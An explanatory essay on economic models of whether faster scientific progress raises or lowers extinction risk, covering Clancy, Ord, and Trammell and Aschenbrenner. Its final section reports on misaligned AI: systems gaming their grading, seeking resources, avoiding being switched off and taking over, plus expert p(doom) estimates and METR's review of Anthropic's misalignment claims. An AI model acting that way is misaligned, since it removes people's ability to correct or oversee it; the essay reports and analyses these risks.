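The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity reaches the next regime before a pandemic ends civilization. It is about 99 percent by the experts' forecasts and almost 100 percent by the superforecasters', so the whole term is very close to *e* × *V*. An extra year in the time of perils therefore reduces the expected value of the future beyond the present regime by a fraction of about *e*.

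Clancy measures *V* in years of today's world welfare, each equal to the welfare of everyone now alive over one year. He converts the superforecasters' 0.01 percent chance of extinction by 2100 to a yearly chance of 0.00016 percent, or one in 625,000, and the experts' 1 percent chance to 0.02286 percent a year, or about one in 4,400.

Based on the superforecasters' estimates, a year of science is worth 11 days, or 0.03 years, of today's world welfare. Dividing 0.03 by 0.0000016 gives about 19,000. If the future beyond the present regime is worth more than 19,000 years of today's world welfare, the loss is larger than the benefit.

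| Forecast | Yearly chance of extinction | Science loses if *V* is above, realistic version | Science loses if *V* is above, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | About 19,000 years | About 91,000 years |
| Experts | 0.02286% | About 95 years | About 470 years |

The threshold depends much more on the choice of forecast, which changes it about 200-fold, than on the choice between the two versions, which changes it about fivefold. In the simpler version, Clancy expects the present regime to produce about 94 years' worth of today's world welfare before it ends. The experts' thresholds are so low that, in the realistic version, another year of science would do more expected harm than good if the future after the regime ends were worth about as much as the future before then.

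These thresholds are somewhat too low, because the extra term is calculated as if the time of perils started immediately. If it starts in 15 years, there is a 26 percent chance that the present regime will have ended by then, and the thresholds should be about a third higher. This correction matters little, since estimates of the future's value differ by factors of thousands.

### What is the future worth?

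The thresholds are measured in years of today's world welfare, so a year in a richer or more populous world counts as more than one. On Clancy's logarithmic scale, life at ten times today's income is a little more than twice as good as life now. If Tyler Cowen is right that civilization has 700 or 800 years left, and people are ten times as rich throughout, the future is worth at most about 1,700 such years. That is well above the experts' thresholds and well below the superforecasters'. Someone who accepted Cowen's guess would want to slow science down if the experts were right and speed it up if the superforecasters were.

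Varying the discount rate gives a wider range of answers. The table uses different yearly rates, with a constant population and income growth of 1 percent a year. The last row instead uses Bostrom's figure of a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, with no discounting or income growth.

| How to value the future | Worth in years of today's world welfare | Does science lose on the experts' forecasts? | Does it lose on the superforecasters'? |
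|---|---|---|---|
| 2% discount rate | About 60 | No | No |
| 1.1% discount rate | About 130 | Only in the realistic version | No |
| 0.2% discount rate | About 1,750 | Yes | No |
| 0.05% discount rate | About 22,000 | Yes | Only in the realistic version |
| Bostrom's billion years | About 125 million | Yes | Yes |

In 2023, the lowest discount rate that the US government recommended for very long-run policies was 1.1 percent, so someone could reject faster science on the experts' forecasts without holding unusual views about the future. On the superforecasters' forecasts, rejecting it requires either very little discounting or a future much larger than the present, though even a tiny chance of a very large future can be enough. Clancy gives the example of a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans settle the galaxy and sustain a population a billion times today's for billions of years. That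 chance would be worth at least a million years of today's world welfare.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate tends to raise the value of the future. Suppose someone thinks 2 percent and 0.05 percent are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two rates gives about 1 percent and a future worth about 145 years. Calculating the future's value at each rate and then averaging those values gives about 11,000 years, nearly all of it from the lower rate. The economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of reasoning to argue that discount rates should fall toward the lowest plausible rate for the distant future. Averaging the values seems a better way to handle the uncertainty, because it accounts for the real possibility that the future matters a great deal.

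On the other hand, *V* must also account for bad ends to the regime. An AI takeover that killed everyone would end it too, and the future would then be worth nothing. If half of all exits led to extinction, the average value of the future would be half its value in the good cases. If the likely outcome were worse than extinction, such as permanent tyranny, *V* could be negative, and the extra term would then count in favor of faster science. But halving *V* makes little difference if it starts at 125 million years.

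Some people reject the calculation because they don't think never being born harms anyone. If they leave out the extra term, the benefits of science outweigh the expected harm on Clancy's main assumptions. But if they leave it out because they think only people alive today matter, they also have to ignore most of the benefits of science, which in the model begin 74 years from now, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead. The danger begins much earlier, so on that view the harm would probably outweigh the benefits. The view more favorable to science is that we should make life better for whoever will exist but have no reason to make sure that anyone does. That view is coherent, but it implies that if everyone agreed to stop having children, nothing of value in future generations would be lost.

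### It may be too late to delay the danger

So far, pausing science for a year has always delayed the time of perils by a year. A pause may no longer do this, because the necessary discoveries could already be in published papers and become usable through AI or cheaper equipment. If so, and if basic science isn't what limits progress in AI, a pause would reduce future incomes and health without making anyone safer.

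In this "too late" case, science is worth doing at any peril rate short of certain death. Under the experts' forecasts, the return in the simpler version rises from 239 to 305, still below the 331 of a safe world because people who die in a pandemic don't live to enjoy the benefits of science. The extra term for extinction disappears, since a pause can't prevent a danger that will arrive anyway.

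Clancy thinks that if the experts are right about the size of the danger, there is about an even chance that the danger doesn't depend on further discoveries in basic biology. Evidence on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory is only indirectly relevant to this, because even if AI made existing knowledge much easier to use, new knowledge could still make attacks easier or deadlier.

A single yes-or-no probability also leaves out the possibility that a pause would delay only some of the danger. Clancy models the time of perils as starting once, but Bostrom's urn could contain many dangerous inventions, and it might be too late to delay the first but still possible to delay the next ten. If half of the total danger came from discoveries that scientists had already made, a pause would still delay the other half. The extra term would then certainly be about half its full size, instead of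 having an even chance of being full size or zero. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but even if it is too late to delay one particular weapon, the speed of science could still matter for safety.

### Why a 6 percent chance may not settle it

Clancy combines three judgments to estimate the probability that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being closer to the truth than the superforecasters. If they are, he sees a 50 percent chance that the pace of science can still matter. Finally, he sees a 50 percent chance that faster science can't reduce the risk of extinction, for instance by getting humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

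25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

He rounds this to 6 percent and says such precision is a bit of a fiction. He concludes that faster science is more than 90 percent likely to be good for us.

However, a 94 percent chance of being right isn't enough if the harm in the remaining 6 percent of cases could far exceed the benefits in the other 94. Clancy acknowledges this but doesn't do the calculation.

Clancy's own numbers allow a rough comparison. In the 6.25 percent of cases where the risk applies, an extra year of science reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.0226 percent. Averaged over all cases, the loss is about 0.0014 percent. The average benefit is a little under 0.03 years of today's world welfare. Dividing the benefit by the average loss gives a threshold of about 2,000 years of today's world welfare. If the future is worth more than that, Clancy's 6 percent chance is enough to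 make the expected harm of faster science exceed its benefit.

The table shows the calculation with other weights, using the realistic version of the model and including the superforecasters' lower risk estimate. The calculation assumes for now that faster science does not affect extinction when it is too late, or when science can get humanity to safety sooner.

| Chance that the experts are right | Chance that it isn't too late | Chance that faster science can't reduce the risk | Chance that faster science isn't worth the risk | Science loses if the future is worth more than |
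|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 0.3% | About 40,000 years |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | About 5,000 years |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | About 2,000 years |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | About 1,000 years |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 28% | About 400 years |

Reasonable changes to the weights move the probability from 0.3 percent to 28 percent, and the threshold from 40,000 years to 400. Views about how much the future is worth vary far more. Someone who discounts at 1.1 percent a year values the future at about 130 years and would favor faster science in every row, while someone who accepts Bostrom's billion years would oppose it in every row. Even if the superforecasters' own risk were zero, the second person would favor faster science only if the chance that it isn't worth the risk were around one in a million, rather than 6 percent.

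Clancy doesn't let this calculation decide the matter, for two reasons. He distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience, and regards his own as closer to a thought experiment than a model of a physical system. He also thinks that if the superforecasters are right, extinction is too remote to drive decisions, and he would rather pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

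His distrust of the model is reasonable. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of extinction is one in 4,400, one in 625,000 or far lower, and nobody has tested a method for valuing the next million years. A rule that let any tiny chance of an enormous loss override everything else would also be easy to abuse, since anyone could block a project by imagining a large enough disaster. But people who ignore the calculation are still making a judgment about how much the future is worth. Given Clancy's weights, anyone who favors faster science is acting as if the future beyond the present regime were worth less than about 2,000 years of today's world welfare, unless they have some other reason to think the extra risk is smaller than it seems.

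One such reason is among Clancy's three judgments. On those judgments, there is a 12.5 percent chance that the experts are right and that it isn't too late. He splits this evenly between cases where faster science only brings the danger forward and cases where it can also make humanity safer. The table treats the second group as neutral, but it should count in favor of faster science. If faster science lowered the risk in those cases by half as much as it raised the risk in the others, the threshold would double to about 4,000 years. If it lowered the risk by as much as it raised it, the two effects would cancel out. Then, on the experts' forecasts, even someone who valued the future at 125 million years would have almost no reason to object to faster science.

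## Does faster research shorten the dangerous period or bring the end forward?

Faster research could get people through the dangerous period sooner if the right discoveries would make them safe. But if some discovery is going to kill everyone, it may only make that happen sooner. Clancy gave even odds that faster science can't reduce the risk of extinction, though this was mostly a guess.

Ord's essay for Forethought is mainly about the possibility that faster research brings the end forward. Suppose humanity has four years left, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, for a total of 10. A burst of progress puts the whole world a year ahead. If humanity's end has a fixed date, because an asteroid is on its way, people get 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If the end comes from a technology that people invent at a certain stage of progress, it also arrives a year early,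 and they get only 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

When the end moves forward too, the loss is always the year that people skipped, however long the future would have been. When the date is fixed, the gain is the extra year at the end minus the skipped year, or 5 − 1 = 4. Someone who doesn't know which ending to expect should therefore favor faster progress unless they think the chance of a movable end is above 80 percent. In general, the threshold is

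1 − (quality of life now ÷ quality of life in the extra final year)

It is 90 percent if life at the end would be ten times as good as now, but only 9 percent if life would be a tenth better. So Ord's argument weakens the case for progress less than it first seems to, as long as life will keep getting much better.

Ord thinks economists have mostly missed the problem because progress continues forever in their models. In Jones and Summers's calculation, for example, each year gets the benefits that the next year would have had, and there is no last year, when no later benefits would be left to bring forward. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme.

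The album comparison leaves out something important, though. Faster progress might change whether humanity destroys itself at all, and not only when.

### Adding up the risk

The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner study that possibility. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, here the yearly chance of a human-made existential catastrophe. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, *X*. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is then

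*S* = *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>

A hazard rate of 1 percent a year for a hundred years gives a cumulative risk of 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival. Cumulative risk can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. But if it starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the yearly rates never add up to more than about 0.14, and humanity has an 87 percent chance of never destroying itself. A very long future is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero fast enough for that sum to stay finite. Anyone who thinks the danger is high today and still hopes for a long future must believe that this "time of perils" is temporary.

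The effect of going faster depends on where the risk comes from. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because someone could use them in any year that they exist. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new, as in the first atomic test. Some projects involve both. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives the example of a geoengineering project that might permanently reduce the dangers of climate change, but could cause its own catastrophe if people botched it. Waiting would avoid the second danger but prolong exposure to the first.

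### Why moving faster can be safer

Suppose all the risk is state risk, and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The risk that people run at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time they spend there. Adding up over levels of technology instead of over years gives

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

where *δ*(*A*) is the hazard rate at level *A*. Going twice as fast through any stretch of technology halves the risk from that stretch, whatever the hazard rate is.

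For example, imagine four levels of technology with yearly hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 percent, followed by a fifth level that is perfectly safe. One society spends 20 years at each dangerous level and another spends 10.

| Chance of a catastrophe by | Slower society | Faster society |
|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Year 40 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Year 80 | 19.7% | 10.4% |

The faster society looks more reckless for the first 46 years, because it reaches the most dangerous level while the slower society is still at a fairly safe one. But its total risk ends up about half that of the slower society. In slides for a January conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) suggest this could create an "illusion of risky growth", since people living through the faster path would see only that the danger was rising.

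Stopping is the worst choice in this model. A society that stayed at the second level would face a 0.3 percent risk every year, leaving it a 5 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 3,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end badly.

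An "inevitable" catastrophe can still be very far off, however. At a hazard rate of one in a million per year, a stagnant society would last a million years on average. One estimate puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 per year, so stagnation at such a safe level would add little to the natural dangers humanity already faces. The argument against stopping is strong only if the present level of technology is already dangerous.

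If the hazard rate never falls, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but permanently faster growth sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology advances by the same amount each year, the annual risks are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If technology instead doubles every 50 years, the sum is finite and humanity has some chance of survival.

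All this follows from arithmetic, but the arithmetic is no reason to expect more advanced technology to be safer. If technology has been getting more dangerous so far, speeding it up is a gamble that this will change.

### How getting richer could make people safer

When a quantity rises and then falls as people get richer, economists call the pattern a Kuznets curve. Air pollution has followed this pattern in many countries, where factories made cities filthy and richer citizens later paid to clean them up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk might follow the same curve, even if every new technology would make the world more dangerous without precautions.

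They build partly on *Life and Growth* (2016) by Charles Jones, who is not the Jones of Jones and Summers. In his main model, inventors can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and being alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. Past a certain point, society moves its inventors toward saving lives and accepts slower growth, a change Clancy calls a "pivot to safety".

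In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, society could consume an amount *A* but may keep only a share *x* of it, giving up the rest for safety. It might ban a profitable but risky process, for example, or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *k* × *A*<sup>*α*</sup> × *x*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *k* is a constant and *α* and *β* are positive. Better technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it. A planner chooses *x* in each year to make total welfare as high as possible, while discounting the future at an ordinary rate. The planner doesn't need to care especially about people in a million years.

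The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure this with a number *γ* and use the welfare formula

*u* = (*C*<sup>1−*γ*</sup> − 1) ÷ (1 − *γ*)

where *C* is consumption and a level of 1 is just enough to make life worth living. With *γ* = 1.5, a society that consumes 4 units has a welfare of 1, and giving up a quarter of its consumption would cost it about 15 percent of that welfare. A society that consumes 64 units has a welfare of 1.75, and giving up a quarter would cost it only about 2 percent. Safety is therefore much cheaper for the richer society, measured in what people actually care about.

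If *γ* is above 1, the best policy eventually lowers the hazard rate fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If *γ* is below 1, the hazard rate levels off and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Clancy's logarithmic measure of welfare is the borderline case, *γ* = 1, where the hazard rate keeps falling but too slowly to avert an eventual catastrophe. The preferred value is 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. But such estimates come from how people save, work and take financial risks, and nobody has tested whether they also describe how a civilization would trade consumption for survival.

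In their main example, the risk of humanity destroying itself is about 0.1 percent a year today, technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year. The risk rises to just under 0.2 percent a year around 2050 and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself.

They then suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. The world skips the risk it would have run in those ten years, which lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small improvement for such a large jump. Halving the yearly risk for about 18 years would raise the chance of survival by about as much.

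The example also requires great patience and sacrifice. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because in the long run the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year, taking over 170 years to halve. A century after the peak, society would be giving up more than two-thirds of what it could consume. People would still consume about twice as much as at the peak, because technology would let them produce seven times as much. But governments would have to keep imposing these sacrifices for centuries to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened.

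### When the danger is in the discovering

Faster research doesn't reduce the danger if the danger comes from each discovery. Another model in Jones's *Life and Growth* treats technological development as Russian roulette, with some chance that each new discovery kills everyone. Pulling the trigger ten times carries the same risk whether it takes an hour or a day, but stopping early lowers the risk. In Jones's model, if *γ* is above 1, society eventually becomes rich enough to prefer to stop. His later model of AI also treats risk this way.

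Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Jones's Russian roulette is the case where *ζ* is 1. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2<sup>*ζ*</sup> but halves the time spent on a given stretch of technology.

| *ζ* | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk from the same discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
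| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Twice as high |

Faster progress is therefore more dangerous if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. This could easily happen. Researchers who run ten risky experiments in a row can learn from each one before starting the next, but they lose that chance if they run all ten at once. Regulators who can inspect one new technology a year may approve several without proper inspection if ten arrive together. But some safeguards cover many experiments at once. A city that tests its wastewater for new viruses can watch for leaks from twenty laboratories almost as cheaply as from one.

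Good policy makes it easier for faster progress to be safe, because a greater danger justifies stronger precautions. Once society has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, the value of *ζ* at which faster progress becomes harmful rises from 1 to

1 + *β* ÷ (*γ* − 1)

The threshold is 5 with the values from their main example, but it is still 1 before society has begun to make such sacrifices. The higher threshold also relies on safeguards that protect against many experiments at once, like the wastewater tests. It would be lower for equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately. The two authors don't regard this part of their work as a thorough study of transition risk.

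In the 2024 draft of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly ask what happens when people speed up from a given path. They conclude that this typically raises risk only if policy is extremely bad or speed itself is dangerous. In the December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they instead ask which speed is safest. They conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below it, going faster makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a post about the paper by the business newsletter 2PM, faster growth increases transition risk if each further increase in speed adds more hazard than the last. It may then be possible to go too fast, but as long as there is any state risk, the safest speed is still above zero.

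That conclusion rules out stopping but not slowing down, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the danger will end after another century's worth of progress at today's speed. State risk is constant, and transition risk rises with the square of the speed. In one world, state risk is now 0.1 percent a year and transition risk is 0.025 percent. In the other, state risk is 0.025 percent and transition risk is 0.1 percent.

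| Speed of progress | Chance of a catastrophe, mostly state risk | Chance of a catastrophe, mostly transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 19% | 10% |
| Today's | 12% | 12% |
| Twice today's | 10% | 19% |
| Four times today's | 12% | 33% |

The safest speed is twice today's in the first world and half of today's in the second. At today's speed the two worlds have the same total risk, so even someone with a perfect forecast of that risk couldn't tell from it whether to speed up or slow down. Most of the forecasts in the tournament likewise give the chance of a disaster by some date, but not how much of that chance comes from what people already know how to do.

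### When safety keeps its own calendar

Faster research can also backfire if it advances dangerous technologies but not protective measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology, (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. Here *t* is time in years, and a higher *k* means faster technological progress. The safety factor reduces the hazard more each year, but faster progress doesn't speed this up.

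The hazard rate is therefore proportional to (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*−2</sup>. If *k* is below 1, safety improves fast enough to keep the total risk finite. If *k* is 1 or more, the total risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The table compares *k* = 0.5 with *k* = 1.5, both starting at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year.

| Chance of surviving for | Slower progress (*k* = 0.5) | Faster progress (*k* = 1.5) |
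|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98% | 83% |
| 1,000 years | 98% | 54% |
| 10,000 years | 98% | 14% |
| Forever | 98% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls on both paths, so people on the faster path would see the world getting safer every year and might think they were safe. A single leap in technology would do less damage than permanently faster progress. If the leap doubled the level of technology on the slower path at every later date, it would double the cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival from 98 to 96 percent.

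Faster research probably doesn't speed up some protective measures. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty and more years to learn whether the other parties are complying. Doctors can't find out what a drug does after 20 years without waiting 20 years. But better technology speeds up other protections, including vaccines and the sensors that inspectors use, so the example is an extreme case.

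In Clancy's model, an extra year of science makes the time of perils start earlier but doesn't make it end earlier. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, both the start and the end come earlier, which is why Clancy finds a danger in faster science that they don't.

The economist Li Gan has studied the same conflict in models of advanced AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety researchers need time and computing power to learn how to control more capable systems. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but it gives the researchers more time before each new system arrives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, adds that a complete pause stops transition risk while it lasts, and that state risk falls during the pause as safety knowledge grows.

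In one scenario in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research, and then follows the same path of development up to a year late, the chance can fall to 8 percent. Waiting alone would achieve less, because the company also does much more safety research than it otherwise would. The numbers come from a forecasting group's judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't measure the danger. Gan also observes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional. In their basic model, people can speed up or slow down, but they can't choose to develop defenses before weapons.

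### Will people really pay for safety?

The Kuznets curve depends on people responding sensibly as the danger and their own wealth increase. It rests on the assumptions that money can buy enough safety and that governments will spend it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the first assumption by requiring *β* to be larger than *α*. This means that if people kept consuming the same amount and devoted all further technological gains to safety, the world would get safer. If that isn't true, a catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to nothing. They assume it for that reason, not because anyone has measured it. The assumption seems reasonable for pandemics, since clean air and rapid vaccines would protect people against many viruses. It seems much less reasonable for Bostrom's easy nukes, because it is hard to think of anything except constant surveillance that people could buy to protect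 a city.

The philosopher David Thorstad also questions the link between wealth and safety. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, but thinks its supporters misidentify the source of risk. In an earlier version of the model, risk came from consumption, so a society could make itself safer by consuming less, as when people give up flying to protect the climate. But the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, and consuming less would not make an engineered virus less dangerous.

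Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this problem. It partly does, because risk now rises with technology and the sacrifices can include bans and safety research as well as lower consumption. But they still assume that enough sacrifice always works. The first version of the paper, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), had already found that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the economy and safety research ran into diminishing returns. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with advice from Trammell, recommended that readers not change their views much because of that version. The later drafts are better, but they still describe a coherent possibility without evidence that the world works that way.

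The second assumption, that governments will act, looks weaker. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far too little to prevent catastrophes, even by the cost-benefit standards they apply to road safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this objection and accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also quote Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar per million of world output. They think this figure greatly understates what people already sacrifice, because it leaves out regulatory costs and spending aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

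Spending too little does not by itself reverse the result. A government that always did half of what it should could still bring the hazard rate down if it did more as its citizens got richer. The serious problem would be a government whose efforts didn't grow with the danger.

Rivalry can have that effect. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's announcement of his first draft, objected that rival countries will keep paying for dangerous weapons however rich they are. The Cold War supports this. Incomes in the United States and the Soviet Union at least doubled between 1950 and 1986, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 to about 70,000. It has since fallen to around 12,000, mainly because the rivalry ended rather than because the superpowers became rich enough to want more safety. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of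 human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, adds that a country which pays to reduce the risk of extinction protects everyone else for free. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. Companies also earn more from new capabilities than from safeguards whose benefits their competitors share.

There is better evidence that research itself responds to new threats. In 1981, American doctors reported the first cases of what became known as AIDS. Federal spending on AIDS research grew from a few million dollars in 1982 to about $1 billion a year in the early 1990s, roughly a tenth of the National Institutes of Health's budget. Drug combinations became available in 1996, and yearly deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. The response to Covid-19 was much faster. Moderna gave the first volunteer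 an experimental vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorized several vaccines within a year.

These cases support the idea that richer and more scientifically advanced societies can defend themselves sooner. The Covid-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, much of it aimed at other diseases, so faster science before 2020 would probably have helped. But both responses came after people had begun dying in large numbers. AIDS had killed more than 300,000 Americans by the end of 1995, and about three million people died because of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020.

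Scientists are also less useful when they have to change direction suddenly. Hill, Yin and colleagues found in 2025 that the further researchers moved from their previous subject, the less influential their new work tended to be, including when they switched to Covid-19. Interest can also fade as quickly as it appears. Researchers in Texas had a vaccine against SARS, a close relative of Covid-19, ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find anyone to pay for them. Research that peaks after each disaster can help against dangers that return in similar forms, but not against a disaster that leaves nobody to respond.

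### A lost year or a safer future?

Ord worries about losing a year, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the chance of permanently avoiding a catastrophe. Their arguments are compatible, and a simple calculation connects them.

Suppose progress of every kind, including progress in safety, jumps ahead by a year. People lose the year they skip, which has a welfare of *q*. They also avoid that year's state risk, *δ*, which might have cost them everything still to come, with an expected value of *W*. Transition risk drops out, because people take the same steps either way. The jump is therefore good if

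*δ* × *W* > *q*

If there is no danger this year but a later stage brings a fatal invention, *δ* is zero. Skipping the year then gains people nothing and brings the end forward, as in Ord's shorter album. If the hazard rate is already 0.1 percent, skipping the year is worth it if the future is worth more than 1,000 years of today's welfare.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten humanity's life expectancy if existential risk never falls toward zero. A society that stayed indefinitely at an annual risk of one in 10,000 would last 10,000 years on average. If growth permanently raised the risk to 1 percent a year, the society would last about a century on average after that. Its chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases, so the cumulative risk is the same, although nearly everyone would prefer the first future.

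Nuclear weapons are the clearest existing state risk. The superforecasters' estimate implies a roughly one in 100,000 chance each year that nuclear war causes extinction. On that estimate, getting through the nuclear age a year sooner is worth giving up a year of present life only if the future is worth more than 100,000 years like this one. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of a billion years would make that trade. Someone who discounts the future at 1.1 percent a year would not, because even with incomes growing by 1 percent a year, they would value the future at only about 130 years like this one.

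In Clancy's model, caring more about the distant future is a reason to slow science down, which is the usual pattern in the debate. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, it is a reason to speed everything up, and people who care mostly about the next few decades have the better reason to go slowly, since they would face the rising danger without living to see it fall. Engineered pandemics fit Clancy's model better for now, because most of the danger he describes hasn't arrived yet. If it does arrive, and if protection depends on further research, concern for future people could become a reason to speed research up.

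## Does superintelligent AI change the calculation?

In Clancy's model, superintelligent AI could arrive in any year, after which past trends would no longer be a guide, and a pause in science wouldn't change when it arrives. This makes sense in a study of biology, but it leaves out AI research, which could end up doing the most good or the most harm.

Superintelligent AI differs from other products of research in two ways. It could make plans, unlike a virus or a bomb, so it might act against people's interests even if nobody wanted it to. It could also do research itself, which would bring forward cures, weapons and everything else that scientists might discover.

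### An invention that might act on its own

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behavior that scores well, rather than by writing out its goals as rules. The behavior that scores well isn't always what people wanted. Researchers call an AI misaligned if its goals conflict with people's.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain why a misaligned AI could be dangerous without being hostile to anyone. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to succeed if it had more energy and computing power and if nobody could switch it off. Companies and armies would also have reasons to let it make more of their decisions, because they could then act faster than rivals that waited for human approval. Once it had taken over, people could no longer correct its goals.

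Growiec and Prettner break this kind of catastrophe into steps. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance that it then takes over. Let *p*<sub>3</sub> be the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*<sub>4</sub> the chance that goals which were right at first go wrong later. The chance of catastrophe is

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × (*p*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>) × *p*<sub>4</sub>)

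If every step has a 50 percent probability, the total is 19 percent. The total is almost the same if such AI is certain to come and the other three steps have probabilities of 30, 30 and 50 percent. Nobody has a good way to measure any of the four, and the estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

| Who | Chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI |
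|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Under 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | About 3% |
| Toby Ord | About 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | About 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Over 95% |

Some of these people gave their estimates in passing in interviews, and the estimates don't all refer to the same outcome or period. Still, the superforecasters' figure for AI is 38 times their figure for engineered pathogens, so even the group least worried about biology thinks AI is much more dangerous.

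Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for thinking the models safe weakens as they become more capable.

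Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *“Sock puppets”* (Forbes Australia, 2026) explains the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. METR's judgment is compatible with this warning, because METR assessed the models of July 2026 and Christiano was looking up to three years ahead.

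### A researcher that speeds up research

AI companies are already using AI to build better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude didn't work entirely on its own in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

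If AI leads a quarter of the work but people still have to check everything, research gets less than a quarter faster. Even if AI did that quarter instantly, the rest would take 74 percent as long as all the work did before, so research would go only about 35 percent faster. But AI also helps with most of the remaining work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

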